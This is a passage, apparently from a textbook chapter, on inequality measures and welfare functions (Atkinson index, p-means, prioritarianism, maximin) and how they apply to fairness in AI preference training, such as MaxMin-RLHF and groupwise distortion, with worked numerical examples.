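Few people have an opinion about whether ε should be 0.5 or 2. Atkinson gave ε a meaning with the leaky bucket thought experiment, in which he asked how much of a small transfer must reach the recipient for the judge to think it worth making.

Under Atkinson's function, a small extra unit for someone who has x adds x^(−ε) to the judge's total. If the giver has r times as much as the receiver, a unit therefore adds r^(−ε) times as much when the giver has it as when the receiver does. The judge accepts the transfer if at least a fraction r^(−ε) of each unit reaches the receiver.

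| Giver is better off by a factor of | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At ε = 2, the judge would take a unit from someone ten times better off than the recipient even if 99 per cent of it were lost in the transfer. Anyone who finds that excessive has an ε below 2. Creedy complains that even professional economists still report the index with completely inappropriate values of ε, and the leaky-bucket test is an easy way to spot such values.

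Under the Atkinson index, the share of a transfer that a judge will accept losing depends only on the ratio between what the two people have. A judge who accepts a loss of half between people with 20 and 10 must accept the same loss between people with 2,000 and 1,000. Gini welfare depends on ranks instead, so it can lead to a different decision. In the earlier transfer between C's two best-off groups, with 28 and 16 units, a Gini judge needed only a third of the transfer to arrive. An Atkinson judge with ε = 1 needs 16/28, or 57 per cent.

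The same Atkinson index also represents different amounts of inequality at different values of ε, so an organisation that reports the index without ε tells readers very little. Creedy illustrates this with a cake shared between two people. An index of 0.25 means that the larger slice is 93 per cent of the cake if ε is 0.5, and 84 per cent if ε is 0.9. At ε = 0.2 the index cannot reach 0.25, because it is only 0.16 even when one person gets the whole cake.

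### One family of averages

The equally distributed equivalent is a generalised mean, or *p-mean*, with exponent p = 1 − ε:

M_p = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^p]^(1/p)

The index is 1 − M_p/μ, so multiplying the mean μ by one minus the index gives M_p. Several familiar rules belong to this family.

| ε | p | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Average | 10 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | | 9.33 | 9.52 | 13.01 | 7 |
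| 1 | 0 | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 8.39 | 9.13 | 12.09 | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | Harmonic mean | 6.00 | 8.57 | 10.57 | 7 |
| ∞ | −∞ | Minimum | 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 7 |

*Nash welfare* is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains. C ranks first in every row except the last, and B overtakes it only when ε exceeds about 6.2.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) justifies this family of curves by deriving it from a short list of requirements. For each requirement, the right-hand column below gives a rule that fails it.

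| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Welfare rises if someone gains and nobody loses | Mean × (1 − Theil) |
| Symmetry | It does not matter which person gets which benefit | Extra weight for named customers |
| Continuity | Very small changes in benefits cannot overturn a strict ranking | Comparing the worst-off first and using everyone else only to break ties |
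| Independence of unconcerned agents | People who get the same under both options do not affect the ranking | Gini welfare |
| Independence of common scale | Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number does not affect the ranking | Kolm's exponential function |

A theorem of the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman shows that a rule meeting all five requirements must rank policies by a sum of powers or logarithms, which gives the same ranking as some p-mean. Cousins also requires that doubling every benefit doubles welfare and that welfare is 1 when everyone has 1. These two requirements set the units, and only the p-means meet all seven. The principle of transfers then rules out any p above 1. The minimum belongs to the family only as a limit because a gain to anyone but the worst-off leaves it unchanged, which violates strict monotonicity.

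Cousins's conclusion that the p-means are effectively the only reasonable family is too strong, because it depends on the fourth axiom, which is contested. Someone who thinks a person's claim depends on their rank will reject that axiom. For most of the French respondents whom Aymeric and Magdalou surveyed, a rank-based function fitted their answers better than a sum of separate scores.

Developers who score a system by its losses, such as error rates, need a different part of the family, where p is 1 or higher, because large losses should count for more. Cousins shows that subtracting the losses from a fixed number and treating the result as a benefit generally gives a different ranking, except when the rule is the average or the worst case.

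Welfare is also hard to estimate when a group's benefit is close to zero. With ε at 1 or above, a single person with no benefit makes welfare zero, whatever happens to everybody else. Suppose a system always helps one group and helps an equally large second group 1 per cent of the time. If the second group never got any help, the average benefit would fall only from 0.505 to 0.5, but Nash welfare would fall from 0.1 to zero. A test on 100 members of the second group has a 37 per cent chance of recording no successes, so the developer could report a Nash welfare of zero when the true value is 0.1. Cousins proves that no method of estimation avoids this difficulty, and that it can become arbitrarily bad when the groups have unequal weights.

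### Priority for the worse off

Because Atkinson's function is curved, a benefit counts for more when the person receiving it has less. Philosophers reached the same idea by a different route. In *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a 1991 lecture, Parfit (1995) calls it the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." It is now called *prioritarianism*.

Parfit begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit gives the first child a wellbeing level of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the second child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even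 though that child would gain less.

One could explain this by saying that the city leaves the children less unequal. Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, does not compare the children. It holds that a benefit to the second child matters more because that child's life is going badly, and that it would matter just as much if the child had no sibling. Similarly, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

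Two people can accept the Priority View but disagree about where the family should live, because the answer depends on ε. With ε = 1, the products are 200 for the city and 225 for the suburb, so the suburb is still better. The city is better only if ε is above about 1.9.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formal definition. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by

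g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where w is each person's lifetime wellbeing and g is any function that always rises and is strictly concave. Atkinson's functions are the ones whose rankings survive a common rescaling. Kolm's exponential function is prioritarian too, though it is outside Atkinson's family. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has argued that governments should choose large-scale policies by maximising the expected value of such a sum. As Voorhoeve explains in a review of Adler's book, the extra weight depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms.

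Most developers cannot measure everything this definition requires. It depends on how well people's lives go, but the table of four policies lists only what each group gets from an assistant. Applying the formula to that table gives priority to the groups the assistant helps least, some of which may be doing very well without it.

### Separability

Prioritarians accept Cousins's fourth axiom, which philosophers call *separability* and which says that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on which option is better. Prioritarian rankings also satisfy continuity and the principle of transfers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any ranking with all three properties must be prioritarian, provided that it depends only on people's wellbeing, treats everyone impartially and counts every gain as good.

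The best-known argument for separability comes from Parfit's earlier work on population ethics. If the ranking of two options depended on people neither option affects, we might need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before making a decision about people alive today. Gini welfare has this consequence, as the earlier case of three users showed. Separability also saves work for someone running an AI system, because they don't need to measure how much the system benefits people a change won't affect.

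Temkin rejects separability with a case about space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet. In both versions of the story, the inhabitants start at the same level and would gain the same amount, but in the first they are much better off than everybody else in the universe, and in the second they are much worse off. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice in the second version, whereas a prioritarian must say that the benefit has the same value in both. The prioritarian reply is that what we really regret in the first version is that the asteroid cannot reach needier people elsewhere. This explains away much of the intuition, but someone who grants the point and still sees a difference probably does care about comparisons between people, and should look at rank-based rules again.

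### The same ranking with an egalitarian reason

An Atkinson function can express an egalitarian view as well as a prioritarian one, even though it is separable. At ε = 1, policy C's welfare of 12.09 equals its mean of 14 minus 1.91. An egalitarian can read the 1.91 as the badness of C's inequality, weighed against the goodness of its average. A prioritarian reads the 12.09 as the result of giving more weight to benefits at lower levels, without needing a separate measure of inequality.

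According to the Decomposition Theorem, every prioritarian ranking is identical to a ranking by total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. So nobody can tell from a developer's choices among known outcomes whether the developer was giving priority to the worse off or trying to reduce inequality.

The two readings differ about policy D. An egalitarian counts D's perfect equality in its favour. A prioritarian gives D credit for leaving its worst-off group with more than A or C does, but none for the equality itself. The readings also differ about what to report. A prioritarian counts a fall in the Atkinson index as an achievement only if somebody is better off for it, and so would publish ξ.

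### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Utilitarians already have a reason to spread money across people, because an extra pound usually does less for the wellbeing of someone who has more. Prioritarians add that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance," as Parfit puts it, meaning that an equal gain in wellbeing matters less when it goes to someone who is already doing well.

The claim about money is empirical and has exceptions. Parfit notes that better-off people sometimes benefit more from a resource. With AI tools, for example, an expert programmer may gain more from an extra hour of computing than a beginner does. Such exceptions do not affect the moral claim, because it does not depend on how people turn resources into wellbeing.

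When benefits are measured in money, one ε can contain both. Suppose wellbeing is w = x^(1−ρ), where ρ sets how fast the returns to money diminish, and the moral value of wellbeing is w^(1−γ), where γ sets the degree of priority. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The moral value of x pounds is then x^((1−ρ)(1−γ)), which is an Atkinson function with

ε = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − γ)

If ρ and γ are both 0.5, then ε is 0.75. If one person has 16 times as much money as another, an extra pound adds a quarter as much to the richer person's wellbeing. The richer person also has four times as much wellbeing, so each extra unit of it counts half as much. The pound therefore counts an eighth as much, which matches 16^(−0.75) = 1/8.

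Other judges arrive at the same ε with different views.

| Judge | ρ (returns to money) | γ (priority) | ε for money | ε for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Moderate prioritarian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Strong prioritarian | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These three agree about every distribution of money, but they can disagree when the benefit is wellbeing itself, for example when a system relieves pain. A developer who chose an ε of 0.75 for money and kept it for wellbeing scores would count diminishing returns twice. For the moderate prioritarian, this mistake raises the effective ε for money from 0.75 to 0.875.

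The opposite mistake is to leave out priority without noticing. Evidence about how much people value extra money for themselves can be used to estimate ρ, but not γ. Aouad and colleagues use the population's average utility as the target for training language models, which sets γ to zero. Adding priority to their method would require more than a new exponent, because their utilities can be negative and the p-means need a scale with a meaningful zero.

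The philosopher John Broome has used this overlap to question whether prioritarianism is a separate view. If we add up g(w), we could call g(w) the person's wellbeing and call ourselves utilitarians. The usual answer is that we must measure wellbeing independently of the moral ranking we want. Adding up that measure and adding up a concave function of it then give different rankings. Few developers have such a measure, and without it they cannot say how much of their ε reflects priority to the worse off.

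### How much priority?

The most common complaint about prioritarianism is that nothing determines how curved g should be. Parfit admits that "we must simply use our judgement" to decide how large a gain to the better-off would outweigh a smaller gain to the worse-off.

Egalitarians who also care about total wellbeing face a similar choice, since they have to weigh equality against the total. Setting ε to zero does not avoid the choice, because zero needs a defence too. The axioms reduce the choice from a whole curve to a single number, and the leaky bucket turns that number into questions people can answer. But two careful people may answer differently, and the Nagel case shows that their answers can change the decision.

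Utilitarians do have a principled defence of zero, however, and it comes from choices under risk.

### Priority and people's own choices under risk

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve describe a single patient, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Anandi. Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before finding out which.

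| Treatment | Wellbeing if severe | Wellbeing if slight | Expected wellbeing | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Anandi's expected wellbeing is higher with the treatment for the slight impairment, but a prioritarian who applies g with ε = 0.5 to each possible outcome recommends the other treatment. Nobody else is affected, so it is unclear whose interests this recommendation serves.

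Otsuka and Voorhoeve then replace Anandi with two people. Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and only one of them can be treated. The numbers are the same, so the prioritarian gives the same answer for the same reason. Unlike Anandi, however, Bernard has a complaint if Chimwala gets the treatment, because Bernard is worse off than the person who benefits instead.

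One reply limits priority to conflicts between people and lets expected wellbeing decide cases like Anandi's. Another applies g to each person's expected wellbeing instead of to the outcomes, which also gives Anandi the treatment with the better prospects. But this second reply can lead a developer to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse by the developer's own standard. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two users 80 and the other 20, while a safe option would give both 46. Each user's expected wellbeing from the toss is 50, so a developer who applies g to expectations will choose it. However the coin lands, one user will have 80 and the other 20, which at ε = 0.5 is only as good as 45 each and so worse than the safe option.

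Any rule that obeys the principle of transfers must either sometimes reject a gamble that is better for everybody in expectation or sometimes choose an option that is sure to turn out worse. This is also true of Gini welfare, so the objection is no reason to prefer it to Atkinson's function. Utilitarianism avoids both problems, but it gives no weight to how wellbeing is distributed.

Another reply is that perhaps Anandi should not maximise expected wellbeing, because it may be reasonable to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal possible gain. If people's attitude to risk follows the same curve as g, Anandi would also choose the treatment for the severe impairment, and the conflict disappears. Heidari and colleagues interpret their exponent as the risk aversion of someone who does not know which of the affected people they will be. This gives ε another meaning. The result also depends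 on the theory of risk, since the philosopher Lara Buchak starts from the same thought experiment with a different theory and arrives at rank-based weights like the Gini's.

A deployed AI system makes it harder to separate one person's gamble from a conflict between people. If a million users independently face Anandi's odds, the developer knows in advance that the treatment for the slight impairment will leave about half of them at 2 and half at 10. Every user has better prospects with that treatment, but the resulting distribution is worse under an Atkinson function with ε = 0.5. A developer who applies that function to outcomes will withhold the treatment, and owes the users a reason for overriding a choice that all of them might have made.

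## Maximin and the worst-off group

Maximin ranks policies by the benefit of the worst-off person or group. In the table of four policies, it selects B, whose lowest benefit is 7.5 units, over D with 7, C with 6 and A with 2. Maximin doesn't take averages into account, so C ranks third even though it has the highest mean.

### The far end of the Atkinson family

An Atkinson judge with a very large ε makes almost the same choices as a maximin judge. Under policy C, the two lowest groups have 6 and 8 units, so an extra unit for the second group counts (6/8)^ε as much as an extra unit for the lowest. This ratio is 75 per cent when ε is 1, about 6 per cent when ε is 10 and 0.3 per cent when ε is 20. Over the same values, C's equally distributed equivalent falls from 12.09 to 7.12 to 6.53. As ε approaches infinity, the equivalent approaches the lowest group's 6 units, and in the limit only that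 group counts.

Group sizes also stop mattering under maximin. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function that can give some groups extra weight to score choices about whose feedback a developer should collect on a limited budget. It proves that when the function's exponent is sufficiently negative, the weighted and unweighted versions select the same allocation, the one that is best for the worst-off group, so a group with 1 per cent of the weight matters as much as a group with 99 per cent.

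Maximin ranks B equal to a policy that gives every group exactly 7.5, even though B gives one group 20. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off groups first, then the second-worst-off if those are equal, and so on. B therefore wins at the fifth comparison. Chen and Hooker (2022) call this rule leximax in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*. Levelling down can never win under leximin. But everyone above the bottom counts only as a tie-breaker, so a policy that gave the lowest group 7.4 units and everyone else a thousand would lose to B under both rules.

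One practical advantage of maximin is that a developer needs to know only how the benefits rank, not how much they differ. If we replaced every figure in the table with its square or logarithm, B would still come first.

### What Rawls meant the principle to govern

Maximin became famous through the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed the *difference principle*. The principle requires social and economic inequalities to be to the "greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in Freeman, 2024, *A Response*). Economists usually turn this into a ranking of allocations by maximin (Mongin and Pivato, 2021, *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*).

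Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, not for allocations in general. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, lists this structure as the constitution, the judiciary, property law, the economy and the family. The principle compares people's shares of *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities, which people need whatever their plans in life. It ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Applying it to a chatbot's reward model scores goes beyond the subject Rawls had in mind, since a chatbot is not a basic institution and those scores are not primary goods.

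It is doubtful that Rawls gave priority to the single worst-off person. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals.

In Rawls's best-known argument, people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy or how likely each position is. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst one. Another argument is based on reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, describes how Rawls judged whether everyone gains from an arrangement by comparing it with equal division. In the table, the equal division is D, with 7 units for each group. Every group gains in a move from D to B. A move from D to C gives four groups more but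 leaves the fifth with 6, so that group can object that the others have gained at its expense.

### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging utilities, argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin is plainly irrational and would lead to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would have to stay in New York, however small the risk.

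When maximin is also applied across people, any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to everyone else, however large. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug. Harsanyi would instead have people behind the veil of ignorance assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads them to maximise average utility.

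Rawls replied that the principle was not meant for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients, and that just institutions would rarely face such lopsided trade-offs. Harsanyi answered that scale is irrelevant to the examples, which seems right, since a health ministry could face the same choice about thousands of patients. Rawls's claim that such trade-offs are rare is also less reassuring in machine learning, where an optimiser searches a huge number of policies and can find one that sacrifices a great deal for a tiny rise in the minimum.

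A better reply is that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that leaving out probabilities expresses Rawls's commitment to autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's use of equal probabilities expresses an ideal of impersonality. On this reading, Rawls did not make a mistake in decision theory. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, similarly defend the difference principle against a later critic. They argue that the critic's models favour utilitarianism from the start because they treat a collective choice like an individual's.

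These replies may successfully defend the difference principle as a standard for basic institutions. They are much weaker when applied to a developer, who usually knows roughly how many users belong to each group and so has less reason to ignore the odds. Applying maximin to a single AI system requires a separate argument, perhaps that falling below some level of service would be a harm nobody should have to bear.

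Someone who finds maximin too extreme can also limit it with a rule that Chen and Hooker describe, which adds up everyone's benefits after adjusting them by a threshold, Δ. Anyone within Δ units of the worst-off counts as having only what the worst-off has, and anyone further up counts as having their own benefit minus Δ. The rule ranks options by total benefit when Δ is zero and matches maximin when Δ is very large. In the table, C ranks first until Δ exceeds 14.5, after which B ranks first. Δ may be easier to discuss than ε because it is in units of benefit.

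### Do maximin systems add up to a maximin society?

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, North and South, and two AI systems, one that books clinic appointments and one that tutors pupils. Each system has two possible settings.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, even setting | 3 | 3 |
| Clinic, uneven setting | 2 | 9 |
| Tutor, even setting | 3 | 3 |
| Tutor, uneven setting | 9 | 2 |

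Maximin selects the even setting for each system, which leaves both neighbourhoods with 6 instead of the 11 they would have had under the two uneven settings. Leximin makes the same choices, so breaking ties does not help. In a 2024 paper, Ulrik Franke described this problem as a missing aggregation property of the difference principle. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to that paper, agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

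The example is valid, but it depends on North doing badly in one system and well in the other. If benefits add up and the same group is worst-off under every setting of every system, the problem disappears, because that group has the lowest total in society and each system maximizes its contribution to that total. So the objection is weaker for people whom nearly every system serves badly, and advocates of maximin often have these people in mind.

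Local maximin can also go wrong because the group that a system serves worst may be well off in other respects. Suppose North has 50 units from other sources and South has 10. An assistant can give them 4 each, or give North 2 and South 9. Local maximin chooses the first option, which leaves South with 14 units in total instead of 19.

Other rules can have both problems too. If the even settings gave 5 to each neighbourhood, Nash welfare would also choose them, because 5 × 5 is more than 2 × 9, and each neighbourhood would end up with 10 instead of 11. Within the Atkinson family, the plain average is the only measure for which separate systems' scores always add up to their combined score. Maximin is the most vulnerable because it accepts any loss to better-off groups if the worst-off group gains.

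A system that set everyone's taxes and benefits would come closer to what Rawls had in mind. But philosophers disagree about where the basic structure ends, and Freeman is part of a long-running debate over whether the difference principle should shape contract and tort law.

### Training a language model for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought maximin into preference training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first showed that a single reward model trained on all users can predict a minority's choices poorly. As the majority grew from half of the users to ten-elevenths, the model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 67 to 72 per cent. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall accuracy of 69 per cent in both cases, so a developer tracking only that figure would have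 missed the drop in accuracy for the minority.

Their method replaces the single reward model with several:

1. Assign each user to whichever reward model best predicts that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Estimate the average reward that the current language model earns from each group, and find the lowest.
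4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Then return to step 3, where a different group may now be the lowest.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 users with two kinds of preference, and the model being trained was Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 also judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original's on 50 prompts. The results below, in per cent, come from three data sets, each with its own pair of groups.

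| Group | Maximin | Single reward, users 1:1 | Single reward, users 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The paper describes an even mix of users for the maximin model, so it is fairer to compare that model with the 1:1 column than with the last column, where group B is the minority. Maximin's advantage for group B is then 8, 2 and 3 points, rather than 10 to 15, and with 50 prompts the smaller two could easily be chance. Group A did no worse under maximin.

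The experiment also introduced separate reward models at the same time as the maximin objective. Averaging the separate models' rewards, instead of applying maximin, might have helped the minority too. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the harm to minorities to reward learning and changes only that stage, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from keeping the groups' preferences separate.

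A further difficulty with step 3 is that choices between pairs of answers show how much better one answer is than another, but not how well off the user is. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged, but that group might no longer have the lowest reward.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains maximin as the p = −∞ case of a method that also works for other exponents. *MPO* (2025) relates maximin to the common practice of training on a weighted average of several rewards. An adversary choosing the weights to minimize that average would put all the weight on the worst-served group, so optimizing for the worst-case weights is the same as maximin.

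### When the worst-served group is small

A small group supplies little data, so its reward model is the least accurate, and under maximin that model may steer the whole system. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the two groups equally only once the minority reached about 20 per cent. The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has a bound about ten times as wide.

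Their remedy uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups share, and each group's own data only to learn how much those features matter to that group. They tested this on film reviews, where the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. With a minority of 1 per cent, their method gave the minority an average score of 0.687, compared with 0.590 for MaxMin-RLHF. Training on the true preferences would have given 0.808.

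The results on school mathematics problems were less clear. The new method scored higher when the minority was 10 per cent or smaller (0.288 against 0.137 at 5 per cent), but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 15 and 20 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1 per cent minority than with a 5 per cent one, which the amount of data can't explain, so individual figures from this experiment may be unreliable.

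Mukherjee and colleagues also give what they describe as the first guarantee of how much data the maximin objective needs. The part of that requirement that comes from identifying the worst-off group grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is now the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies this part by 16.

Noise also biases the estimated minimum downward. Suppose ten groups all truly receive 5 units, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will average about 3.5, and chance alone will determine which group has it. A developer who then retrains the system for that group is responding to sampling error.

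### Guarantees for overlapping groups

MaxMin-RLHF puts each user in one group and gives everybody the same model. But real users belong to many groups at once, and a system that knows something about its users can answer them differently. The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) keeps a separate recommendation for each group named in advance, blends the recommendations for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from one comparison per user.

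Brodkey and colleagues measure success for each group by *distortion*, defined in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility achieved. The best achievable utility for a group is what the best single policy for that group would give it. Their guarantee covers all named groups at once, including overlapping ones, but the error grows as a group gets smaller.

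One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, which means it got about 93 per cent of what its best single policy would have given it. A standard method that learns one policy for everyone scored 1.28, or 78 per cent. Choosing coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under the standard method. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, and the theory provides no guarantees for the noise-free setting used to produce these figures.

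Keeping distortion low in every group is a different goal from maximin. Suppose one group can get at most 2 units and gets 2, while another can get at most 10 and gets 8. The first group's distortion is 2/2 = 1 and the second's is 10/8 = 1.25. A developer minimising the worst distortion would help the second group, although it already has four times as much. Guaranteeing low distortion in each group also helps little when one decision must apply to everyone, because the groups' interests still conflict.

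### Who counts as a group

The choice of groups can decide which policy maximin selects. Suppose one of the groups with 7.5 units under policy B consists of two equal halves, one with 5 units and the other with 10. Counting the halves as separate groups lowers B's minimum to 5. If the groups under the other policies have no such internal differences, maximin then selects D, where everyone has 7, even though no person's benefit has changed.

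Dividing groups more finely can lower a policy's lowest group average but never raise it. If each person is a group, the result may depend on one user whom the system cannot help or whose data contain a mistake. If the groups are broad, a satisfactory average can hide a badly served minority. MaxMin-RLHF sorts users by their preferences, but the developer still decides how many groups to look for.

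### Averaging the bottom 30 per cent

Averaging over more of the people at the bottom makes the result less fragile. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, trained simulated robots for 30 simulated users and reported "egalitarian welfare", which they define as the average utility of the worst-off 30 per cent (here nine users). Chakraborty and colleagues also call their objective egalitarian, but they mean the minimum utility.

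Maximin and the 30 per cent rule, which compares the average for the worst-off 30 per cent of users, can disagree. If the three worst-off of ten users have 1, 9 and 9 units under one policy and 5 each under another, the 30 per cent rule selects the first, which has the higher average (6.3 against 5), and maximin selects the second. The 30 per cent rule therefore lets a developer make the worst-off user worse off to benefit the next two. It may still be closer to what Rawls intended, if the least advantaged are read as a broad group whose benefits we add up.

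Averaging over nine users makes the measure steadier, but training for small groups is still difficult. Kim and colleagues sorted users into clusters with similar preferences and found that training on a cluster with few members could overfit its data, so they gave every user a small influence on every cluster. In one of the four simulated environments, removing that influence lowered the average for all users from 0.577 to 0.551 and lowered the average for the worst-off 30 per cent much more, from 0.481 to 0.364.

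The size of the bottom share can also change the decision. Among the four policies, B has the highest average for the bottom 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Above about 44 per cent, C and A both have higher averages than B, although maximin ranks A last.

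## Deciding what is distributed, among whom and on what scale

The figures in the table used to compare policies A to D depend on what a developer counts as a benefit, whose benefits it lists and where it starts the scale. Each of these decisions can reverse a ranking even when the index stays the same.

### What counts as the benefit

Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to fill one job that pays £30,000. Priya would produce £40,000 of value and has another offer at £25,000. Tom would produce £35,000 and would have an income of £10,000 without the job. The employer makes £10,000 by hiring Priya and £5,000 by hiring Tom. Hiring Priya leaves her with £30,000 and Tom with £10,000, while hiring Tom leaves her with £25,000 and him with £30,000. If the benefit is income, hiring Tom is better by every rule in the earlier sections, because the total is higher, the gap is smaller and the worse-off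 applicant has more.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, call the two quantities in this example "merit" and "outcome". Merit is what the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity or the risk of reoffending, and it is usually what the model predicts. The outcome is what the affected person cares about, such as income or time in jail. Kasy and Abebe argue that leading definitions of fairness rely on merit. By those definitions, an employer who predicted productivity perfectly and maximised profit would always be fair, whatever happened to people's incomes, so hiring Priya would count as fair.

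The same question arises when an index measures how accurately people are judged. If a court's algorithm is right about two defendants, both score 1 for accuracy, even if one goes home and the other spends a year in jail. Someone may think accuracy is what the court owes defendants, but the index still measures equality of accuracy, and a report should not present it as equality of outcomes.

Other common measures also have gaps. Measuring access treats everyone who can use a system as equally well off, however much it helps them. Satisfaction is closer to what people care about, but people with low expectations may be satisfied with little. A learned reward predicts which answer a person would choose, but that may not be the answer that helps them most.

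### Whose benefits to count

Suppose an assistant gives each of its two users 6 units, and a third person cannot use it because it does not support their language. The developer adds that language, and the third person gets 3 units. The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.13 among users but falls from 0.33 to 0.13 among all three people. A developer who tracks only users would conclude that the change increased inequality, even though it helped the worst-off person and harmed nobody.

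Kasy and Abebe make the related criticism that fairness definitions are based only on how an algorithm treats the people it processes. They would instead measure the algorithm's effect on inequality in the whole population, including inequality within groups. By this measure, unequal treatment can be an improvement if it compensates for existing inequalities.

Some systems serve two groups of people with different interests. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separates fairness to users, who want good recommendations, from fairness to items and their providers, who want exposure. Suppose a music service has two listeners and two musicians. One setting gives the listeners 8 units of satisfaction each and the musicians 1,800 and 200 plays. Another gives the listeners 9 and 6 units and the musicians 1,000 plays each. By the Gini index, the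 first setting is more equal for listeners (0 against 0.1) and the second is more equal for musicians (0 against 0.4). Averaging the two indices would still require a judgement about how much listeners matter compared with musicians.

Developers who compare groups must also decide whether each group counts once or in proportion to its size. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to train one policy for several "parties", each of which can be a person or a stakeholder group. They give every party equal weight and describe this as a normative choice. Suppose one party has 900 members and the other has 100. Option A gives each member of the large party 6 units and each member of the small party 2, which averages 4 across parties and 5.6 across people. Option B gives them 4 and 7, which averages 5.5 across parties and 4.3 across people. Option B is therefore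 better on average if each party counts once, but option A is better if parties count in proportion to their size.

### What each rule needs from the scale

The zero and the unit of a scale can each be set by convention. The Celsius zero is just the point where water freezes, so water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C. Many measures of benefit also have a zero set by convention. A satisfaction score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 does not mean that a person got nothing, and relabelling the scale to run from 10 to 20 would lose no information.

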